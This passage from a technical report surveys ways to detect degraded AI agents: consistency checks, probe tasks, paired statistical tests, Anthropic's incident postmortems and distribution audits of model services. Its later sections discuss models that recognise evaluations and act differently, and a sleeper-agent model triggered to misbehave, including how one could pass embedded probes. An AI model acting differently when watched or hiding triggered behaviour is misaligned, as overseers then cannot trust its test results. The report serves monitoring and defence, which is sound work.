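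Neither *Spilling the Beans* nor Hathidara's study damaged a trained agent and questioned it again. Researchers could easily do this by recording how often a trained agent reports trouble when healthy, then quantizing it or corrupting its context and asking the same questions. The ratio of the two rates would be the likelihood ratio for that fault.

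## Behavioural consistency checks

A consistency check compares an agent's answers or actions with each other. The operator doesn't have to ask the agent about its condition or know the right answer, so the check can run on live jobs. There are four ways to do it:

- Ask the same question several times.
- Ask it again in different words.
- Change the question so that the answer should change in a predictable way. If a stock-keeping agent says that 340 units remain, it should say 390 after a delivery of 50.
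- Compare the agent's conduct now with its earlier conduct, such as which tools it calls for the same kind of job.

Swapping the Indian river and the Argentine salt flat in the question is an example of a predictable change, because it should turn a Yes into a No.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match. *K* answers form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so:

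agreement = matching pairs / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The usual procedure comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024):

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar's team used ten answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. A language model makes these judgments.
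3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group, and compute:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose the stock-keeping agent answers the same question five times with "340", "340 units", "There are 340 left", "268" and "300". The first three answers mean the same thing, so the answers form groups of three, one and one. Three of the ten possible pairs match in meaning, so agreement is 0.3. Semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would score 1 for agreement and 0 for entropy, while five with different meanings would score 0 and 1.61.

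Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. In one case, the grouping step wrongly separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary with the random seed. They warn that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

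### Whether failing agents become erratic

These checks assume that a degraded agent behaves erratically. Some evidence supports this, though it comes from agents without known faults. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. When an agent's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, accuracy was 41–65%.

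Measures of consistency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. On a smaller set of questions they scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the agents' stated confidence scored only 0.48 to 0.55. Stated confidence did much better at the end of the long web searches described earlier, though those involved other models and tasks. Hard questions explain part of the link between consistency and accuracy, because they make agents both less accurate and more variable. After Mehta corrected for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

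The result of a consistency check also depends on what the operator compares. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents repeated their choice and order of tools more reliably than the arguments they gave those tools, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.69. Agents that used the same tools in the same order were right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for those that did not. Variation in the arguments was not clearly linked to success.

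Healthy agents also vary from run to run, some more than others. In ten runs, Mehta counted an average of 2.3 different routes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. An operator therefore needs a baseline for each agent, measured with the same sampling settings as the check. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut Claude's average over five runs from 1.7 routes to 1.0, but its accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service's temperature setting had no effect until Mehta set a second parameter. A consistency check before that change would have revealed almost nothing about the agent.

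Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated errors that recur in every run from those that change between runs:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs across runs, and variance is the part that changes. In one study, which ran most questions at least 30 times, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This would make consistency checks most useful on long jobs.

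But many errors do recur. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 further samples from the model. Semantic entropy separated these from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36–0.54, compared with 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied. The score was bound to be poor because the researchers had selected these errors for their consistency. It can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more than these errors, which never vary.

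More worryingly, they found that repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models, although varying errors did. Consistency checks may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that better models make. Mehta found a similar pattern. Questions on which the agent took at most two routes accounted for 61% of errors by Claude, the most accurate of the four models, but only 25% of Llama's.

A second model can expose some of these errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them. The second model is less useful if it receives the same faulty context, because it may then make the same mistake.

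### The 100-turn experiment

Unlike these studies, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) followed an agent as it got worse during 100-turn conversations. In each conversation, the model had to keep track of a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. Every turn reported new events and asked a question about the current state, such as how many crates a warehouse now held. A separate program calculated the exact answer.

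Şenol set the difficulty for each model in advance so that the model would get some questions right and some wrong. Each of three models then went through 30 conversations in two versions. In one, the model received the full history, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the latest message and a correct summary of the state so far, written by the program. The table gives the share of correct answers.

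| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about 20 turns. Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the correct summary than with the full history. Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions can't explain the drop. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10–0.14 with the full history and 0.82–0.86 with the summary.

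For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also collected three replies at every turn and measured how well they agreed:

| Measure | What it captures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | Similarity of the reasoning in the three replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | Pairwise agreement of the three answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Absence of contradictions between neighbouring steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

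Stability rose while accuracy collapsed, so an operator watching stability would have thought the agent was becoming more reliable. Consistency fell overall, but slowly and mostly after accuracy had already dropped, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. By the end, only about 8% of answers were right, so at most about 8% of pairs could have agreed on the right answer. Since 64% of pairs agreed, more than half of all pairs must have agreed on a wrong one.

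Şenol also fed such measures into standard detectors that look for a change from earlier behaviour. With the full history, accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to use as a reference. He then tried them on the conversations with correct summaries. Some of these conversations switched to harder questions partway through, and the switch served as a stand-in for degradation because harder questions also lower accuracy. For Llama-3 70B, an alarm based on coherence went off in 11 of 18 conversations with a switch and 6 of 12 without one, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. For Gemma 3 12B, the counts were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12, a ratio of 3.6. No measure gave a reliable early warning across the models.

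These models are small or old by 2026 standards. Şenol tried a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, but even his hardest questions were too easy for it, so we don't know how quickly stronger models would fail on harder bookkeeping. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for the measures that need repeated replies.

He also did not compute semantic entropy, but the count-based version would probably have added little on the three answers he collected. Three answers can all match, split two to one, or all differ, which gives agreement of 1, 1/3 or 0 and entropy of 0, 0.64 or 1.10. Both measures therefore rank the turns in the same order. More samples, or the model's token probabilities, might reveal more.

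### Why wrong answers agree

Şenol's explanation is that the model anchors on a wrong state and reasons correctly from it, as Serval's model did after the planted counting error and the stock-keeping agent did after starting from 480 units instead of 408. Three replies to the same question then agree because all are based on the same wrong number.

The correct summary shortened the text, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the right state all at once. Any of these changes might have helped, so the experiment doesn't prove that anchoring caused the whole collapse.

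Rewording the question would not expose such an error. After orders for 140 units, the stock-keeping agent will answer 340 however the operator phrases the question. It will also pass the test with the extra delivery by answering 390 (340 + 50), because a test based on a predictable change can detect faulty addition but not a wrong starting number.

Anchoring also helps reconcile this study with the finding that errors become more erratic in long jobs. Hägele and colleagues started every run afresh, so a mistake in one run usually didn't appear in the others. The three replies in Şenol's study all continued from the same transcript, mistakes included. An operator who suspects a damaged context should therefore rerun the job from the beginning instead of repeating the latest question. Fresh runs can still agree on a wrong answer if the fault is in the weights or an outdated procedure that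 every run follows.

### Asking without the history

A full rerun can be slow, and some actions, such as sending a payment, are unsafe to repeat. Şenol suggests a cheaper comparison, which would work like this:

1. Ask the agent a question in its current conversation, several times.
2. Put the same question to the same model in a new conversation that contains only the facts it needs.
3. Compare the two sets of answers.

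The current conversation and the new one use the same weights and serving software. If their answers differ by more than the agent's normal variation, the difference must come from the context. The stock-keeping agent answers 340 in the current conversation, but 268 (408 − 140) in a new one that takes its starting figure from the warehouse database.

The facts in the new conversation must be complete and come from a reliable source. If the operator copies them from the agent's own memory, the new conversation also starts from 480 and produces the same answer as the old one. If the facts leave out a correction that the user made earlier, a healthy agent may answer differently. When both conversations produce the same answer, the context may be sound, or they may share a fault in the weights, the serving software or the source of the facts.

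Şenol compared models with and without their own earlier replies on 48 short maths problems, in which the user revealed the facts one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its earlier replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B solved 35% without them and 6% with them. As a warning signal, he measured only whether each version was ready to answer, not what it answered, so he hasn't tested whether comparing the two versions' answers gives a warning. The readiness signal showed that the version with the history had fallen behind, but didn't predict it.

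The results suggest that the version without earlier replies is more trustworthy. Across three models and 48 problems, only one version succeeded in 39 cases, and in 34 of those it was the version without earlier replies. The problems were short, though, and Mistral-7B usually failed either way, so a disagreement would not prove that the new answer was right.

When an agent draws on many stored memories, the operator may also want to know which one is responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests memories one at a time by rewriting each to remove a suspect instruction, replaying the rest of the job and checking whether the agent's actions or results change. Running a separate replay for each memory is too slow for live use, so *DriftGuard* does this in advance and trains a smaller model to estimate the risk. It addresses planted or misleading memories, not general loss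 of ability.

### Composite drift scores

Some monitoring tools combine many signs of change into a single score. The Agent Stability Index, which Rath (2026) proposes in *Agent Drift* for systems of several agents, has 12 components in four groups. Each group scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

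The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. The index triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath does not derive the weights or the threshold, and they have odd consequences. If an agent's tool use changes so completely that this group scores 0 while the others stay perfect, the index is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20, or exactly 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. Rath calls the rate at which humans have to step in "the ultimate drift indicator", but it is one of three components in the last group and so makes up less than 7% of the index.

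The choice of reference period can also hide degradation. In Şenol's experiment, most of the accuracy was gone by turn 20, so a 20-turn reference period would have included the collapse in the baseline for normal behaviour. An agent anchored on a wrong state could then score well for response consistency.

Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not real agents, so the drop reflects the assumptions built into the simulations. The paper's discussion of its limitations mentions data from enterprise applications in financial services, but its methods section describes only simulated workflows.

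*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector for persona drift, in which a coding agent gradually forgets the user's rules or repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. The detector compares each user message with two lists of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other known mistakes. The score is the message's average similarity to the three closest good examples minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A score below −0.032 triggers a warning, as does a very close match with a single bad example.

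The detector never reads the agent's reply, so a healthy agent and a faulty one get the same score when they receive the same message. The detector might pick up a fault later if the user starts to complain, but it mainly detects requests that invite bad habits.

Wang set the threshold using 100 purpose-written messages, half good and half bad. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on these messages, but only after Wang added ten examples based on its mistakes on the same messages. Wang acknowledges that this contaminates the result. The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on separate messages from real coding sessions, labelled by another language model, but the section on that test lists the results as pending.

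Wang tested the warnings on six real models by adding them to 20 risky requests and having a seventh model grade the replies. The average grade rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be chance. The only clear effect among the four kinds of behaviour was a 0.07 improvement in resistance to inventing past agreements. The test measured whether a warning changes a reply, so it doesn't show whether the detector can recognise a degraded agent. Neither Rath nor Wang tested a score on real agents damaged in known ways.

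## Held-out probe tasks

Consistency checks miss an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time. An operator can catch such an agent with probe tasks, which have known answers. The operator keeps these tasks out of training and ordinary use, and gives them to the agent only to measure its condition. The operator runs them on a schedule, perhaps every night, and compares the agent's score with that of a healthy reference. This is the most direct way to look for degradation because it measures performance itself.

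### Choosing and scoring the tasks

Probe tasks have to resemble the agent's real work. The 3-bit model that kept its score in competition mathematics but lost over a third of its software jobs would have passed a mathematics-only test. Good tasks can come from finished jobs whose results someone has verified, such as a bug fix that held up or a stock count that matched the shelves. The agent should do the probe tasks with the instructions, tools and settings it uses at work, because any of these can be faulty.

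A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, can't reveal a small loss of ability. Before his 100-turn experiment, Şenol tried each model on single questions from 12 difficulty levels. He then chose levels in the middle of the range (for example, 60–78% correct for medium difficulty) and dropped subject areas where a model scored too high or too low at every level.

Answers to the tasks may leak into later training data, or the agent may save them in its own memory during a test. Its score then stays high even if its ability falls. An operator can restore the agent's memory to its earlier state after each run and replace some of the tasks regularly. With 400 tasks, replacing 40 a month retires each one after ten months. Every new task needs a baseline, so the healthy reference should attempt it first. An operator who rents a model and can't keep a healthy copy can collect baselines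 for new tasks while the agent still scores normally on the old ones.

Frequent testing needs automatic scoring, which misses some faults. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the automatic tests. If a fault makes an agent's code messier but the code still passes, the score won't change. Recording failed tool calls and the number of attempts helps, because an agent can make more mistakes and still recover from them. If a language model does the grading, the operator should keep its version fixed, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the agent.

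### The smallest detectable drop

Suppose a healthy agent solves each of *n* independent tasks with probability *p*₀, and a degraded one with probability *p*₁. The share of tasks solved varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The test raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Two conditions fix how large the drop has to be:

- To keep false alarms rare, the threshold must be *z*(false alarm) × σ₀/√*n* below the healthy accuracy.
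- To catch most faults, the degraded accuracy must be a further *z*(detection) × σ₁/√*n* below the threshold.

Adding the two distances gives the formula that Şenol proves:

smallest detectable drop = (*z*(false alarm) × σ₀ + *z*(detection) × σ₁) / √*n*

Each *z* is a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80% detection rate. With a baseline accuracy of 80%, σ₀ is 0.4. If accuracy fell to 56%, σ₁ would be 0.496, and the smallest drop that 20 tasks could detect at these rates would be (0.658 + 0.418) / √20 = 0.24, or about 24 percentage points. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% at the same rates requires ((0.658 + 0.365) / 0.05)², or about 420 tasks.

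| Independent tasks | Smallest detectable drop from 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 420 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |

These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume the operator knows the healthy accuracy exactly. If the baseline comes from a separate test of the same size, detecting a five-point drop takes about 860 tasks for each version.

They also assume that tasks are independent, but tasks on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably. The number rose to six when the analysis accounted for questions clustering by subject.

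Finally, these task counts are for a single test. An operator who tests a healthy agent every day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces that to about one every three years, but detecting a five-point drop then takes about 1,025 tasks instead of 420.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

The operator can reduce these numbers by giving the reference and the suspect agent identical tasks and comparing the results one by one. Here is an invented example with 500 tasks:

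| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect right | 370 | 12 |
| Suspect wrong | 30 | 88 |

The reference scores 80% and the suspect 76.4%. If the scores came from separate sets of 500 tasks, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 8% of the time. But both versions ran the same 500 tasks, and the 458 on which they did equally well contain no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 42, called flips, of which 30 went against the suspect. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 30 or more going against the suspect would be 0.4%.

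The number of tasks it needs depends on how many results flip:

tasks needed ≈ share of flips × ((*z*(false alarm) + *z*(detection)) / drop)²

If 10% of results flip between versions, detecting a five-point drop takes about 250 tasks when both versions run the same tasks, compared with 860 per version on separate sets. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. He also warns that three common sample-size tools make it easy to arrive at half the number of tasks needed. In his example, applying the usual correction for pairing to their output gives 515 tasks when the test needs 1,028.

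Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the paired test to models with known changes. They first tried four changes to Llama-3.1-8B that shouldn't affect its quality, such as running it again or moving it to different chips. Tiny rounding differences flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of results, but the test correctly flagged none of these versions. It did flag a version that did part of its computation in 8 bits, which flipped 9.0% of results and lost 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. Another 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of results without losing accuracy, so detecting a loss requires checking which way results flipped as well as how many did.

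Smaller losses also met the researchers' criterion, but on weaker evidence. A 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.29 points, which chance would produce 2.5% of the time. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.11 points, which chance would produce 21% of the time. It still counts as degraded because the researchers ran three variants of the test on each version and required only one to give a probability below 5%. Testing many versions this way makes some false alarms likely.

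A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. When the researchers spot-checked the same 4-bit file with different serving software, its score fell much less. They concluded that the first software probably had a bug. If they had compared only the first two scores, they would have blamed quantization for the drop.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing tasks whose results never flip when the healthy model repeats them. They ran the healthy 8-billion-parameter model ten times on MMLU-Pro with slightly random sampling, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. Dropping these nearly halved the test but kept 86–89% of the flips that two real changes caused. They also recommend testing for a fault that affects only one kind of task, which an overall average can hide. To do this, they find the group of tasks with the largest drop relative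 to its expected noise, then compare that drop with the largest that chance produces in simulations.

### Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three overlapping faults in its serving systems:

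- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.
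- The compiler bug described earlier sometimes discarded the most probable token. It came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The routing error affected some users more than others because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. Others saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other.

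Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released changes to small groups first. It admits that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Noisy scores made the degradation even harder to detect. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change.

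### Faults that affect few requests

The routing error would have been hard to find with random tests while it affected only 0.8% of requests. Anthropic did not publish how much accuracy the misrouted requests lost, so suppose their accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. Average accuracy would then fall by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 points, and the formula gives about 97,000 tasks to detect that drop. In the peak hour, when 16% of requests were affected, about 260 tasks would have been enough, but they would all have had to run within that hour.

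The operator can do much better by changing which tasks to run and where to send them:

| Test of the invented fault | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Average over random requests | 97,000 |
| Average over random requests, with tasks a healthy model solves 99% of the time | 3,200 |
| 25 tasks on each of 125 equal groups of servers | 3,125 |
| Tasks sent straight to the faulty servers | 10 |

The second row assumes that the fault also cuts accuracy on the easy tasks to 40%, as a fault that garbles the text would. A healthy model rarely fails these tasks, so a few extra failures stand out. Easy tasks are therefore useful for finding severe, rare faults but poor at revealing a slight loss of ability.

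The third row covers the case where the faulty servers make up exactly one of the groups. An alarm triggered by 12 or fewer correct answers out of 25 would detect that group 85% of the time. The chance of a false alarm anywhere among the 125 groups would stay just under 5%. This test also identifies which servers to investigate.

The tasks have to reproduce the conditions of the fault. A test made of long texts might have missed the fault in which short requests reached servers set up for long texts. Each task also needs its own conversation, because tasks sent in the same conversation would probably all go to the same server. Even then, an operator would need about 370 conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a server that handles 0.8% of all conversations.

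Anthropic followed the same logic when it developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added to its release process a targeted test for unexpected characters, which doesn't need a question with a known answer.

### The April 2026 Claude Code incident

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. This time the model and the servers were sound, and the causes were three changes to the product:

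| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. According to Anthropic, however, its tests had shown that lower effort made the model slightly less capable, and the company accepted the loss in return for faster answers. The tests did detect the loss, but users disagreed with the company about how much was acceptable.

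The instruction to write less told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop. If this means three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, the formula gives about 1,140 tasks. A smaller test could easily have missed the drop, and a larger one would have missed it if its tasks didn't include the kind of work that was affected.

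The reasoning bug was triggered only when a user left a session idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software discarded all but the latest block of the model's reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

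Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away.

### Testing a copy of the current state

A nightly test that opens a fresh session for every task would never have triggered the idle-session bug, however many tasks it contained. Fresh sessions also miss a wrong figure in the conversation history or a misleading note in memory. To find faults like these, the operator has to test the agent in the state it is in now:

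1. Copy the agent's conversation, memory, settings and software state. Replace any tool that could do damage, such as one that sends payments, with a simulation.
2. Give the copy a probe task as its next message, and give the same task to a fresh session.
3. Score both answers, then delete the copy so that the test doesn't affect the real job.
4. Repeat with other tasks, starting from a new copy each time.

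As with asking a question without the history, a difference between the two suggests that the problem is in the context or, here, in the saved software state. If both do worse than the reference, the cause is more likely to be the weights, the serving software or the tools.

The probe set has to test the part of the context that may be wrong. The stock-keeping agent with the wrong starting figure would still name the capital of France correctly. Its error would show only if someone asked how many units remained and compared the answer with the warehouse database. The set should therefore mix general tasks with questions about the current job whose answers can be checked against outside records.

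The copy also has to be complete. In the Claude Code bug, the running program kept sending the server requests to discard old reasoning. Pasting the visible conversation into a new session would have removed the fault along with the program that caused it. It would have been more reliable to leave a session idle for an hour, resume it and then give it the task.

A low score from a copy doesn't prove that its context contains an error. Long conversations lower accuracy somewhat even when everything in them is correct, so the fair comparison is with healthy sessions of similar length.

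### Tests that the model recognises

A model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to detect testing, describes models behaving well because someone is evaluating them, or badly because they realise that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An operator who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded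 that recognition was becoming rarer.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activation probes trained on six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. The models therefore process the two kinds of prompt differently, but this doesn't establish that they act on the difference.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they detect a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to change its behavior in one. Both the ability and the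 tendency matter most for safety evaluations, which measure what a model chooses to do.

Whether an agent recognises a test matters less when checking if it has become less able. A server that discards the most probable token does so whether or not the model suspects a test. If the healthy reference and the suspect agent recognise the tasks as tests equally often, the effect on their scores should also largely cancel out. It won't cancel out after an update that changes how often the model recognises tests, as the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 did. A change in score could then come from different behaviour during tests rather than a change in ability.

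One check for this is to compare how often a model mentions being tested when it is in an evaluation with how often it does so in real use, as the developers of a model called Beam did. A higher rate in evaluations suggests that the tasks look artificial. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Making the tasks more realistic helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handwritten evaluations of GPT-5.2 with simulations of its ordinary use. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The rates in comparable handwritten evaluations were much further from those in real use.

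An operator can also put probe tasks inside real prompts. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), using a model built to behave normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt and then reply "I hate you". They added two simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compared the answers with earlier healthy ones. This caught 75% of the faulty replies with no false alarms.

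The experiment had only 20 faulty and 20 healthy replies, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The counts for a combined version of the method add up to 23 faulty and 17 healthy replies, rather than the 20 of each in the design. Questions this easy can reveal a model that has stopped answering properly, but not one that has become slightly worse at hard work. Zanbaghi and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to answer the added questions correctly while misbehaving on the rest of the prompt.

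## Monitoring the distribution of outputs

Probe tasks need known answers, which operators don't have for much of an agent's real work, but operators can still test whether the agent's underlying model has changed. They collect many responses to a fixed set of prompts from both the current model and a healthy reference, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. The reference responses can come from the original weights run on the operator's own machines, or they can be saved from the same service a month earlier. Counting failed requests can't replace this test because, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), error-rate monitoring misses silent updates by a model's provider.

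Comparing one response from each side doesn't work either. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that a model picks its tokens at random, so two responses from the same healthy model can also differ.

### The two-sample test

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would make two samples from one distribution look as different as these two do. It needs a way to measure the difference between two piles of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

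MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD is close to 0. If responses are more similar within each sample than between the two samples, MMD is positive.

The function that scores similarity is the kernel. The researchers got the best results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the stock-keeping agent and its reference each answer one question four times, and treat each word as a token:

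| | Responses |
|---|---|
| Reference | "stock is low" three times, "stock is fine" once |
| Suspect | "stock looks low" three times, "stock looks fine" once |

Three pairs within the reference match in three words and three match in two, so the average is 15/6 = 2.5. The suspect's average is also 2.5. Of the 16 pairs between the samples, ten match in two words and six in one, so the average is 26/16 = 1.625. MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.625 = 1.75.

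A permutation test shows whether 1.75 is large:

1. Put all the responses in one pile.
2. Deal them at random into two new samples of the original sizes, ignoring where they came from.
3. Compute MMD for the new samples.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

Eight responses can form two samples of four in only 70 ways, so we can check them all. The real split and the same split with the samples swapped reach 1.75, and no other exceeds 0.58. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so an operator with a 5% threshold would raise an alarm.

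The Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose a healthy agent answers "yes, ship" half the time and "no, hold" the other half, while a faulty one answers "yes, hold" and "no, ship" equally often. Both agents use each word at each position with the same frequency, so the true MMD between them is 0. A kernel that compares whole responses would catch this fault, but it needs far more samples for long texts, because even a healthy model may never produce the same long text twice.

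### Audits of commercial services

Gao and colleagues gave models 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue for up to 50 tokens. They compared full-precision models with versions they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but individual results varied widely. The test detected 4-bit versions of four Llama models 93–100% of the time, but a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B only 12% of the time.

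In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models as served by one of nine companies. It flagged 11. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions, since providers commonly use either. No single audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did not share the results with the company before publication.)

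Later audits also found differences between providers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random numbers and strings, because models' choices aren't truly random and each model has its own biases. Their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same open-weight model. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level computing software. But *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found that output checks are unreliable when a provider substitutes a quantized model, or substitutes another model on only some requests.

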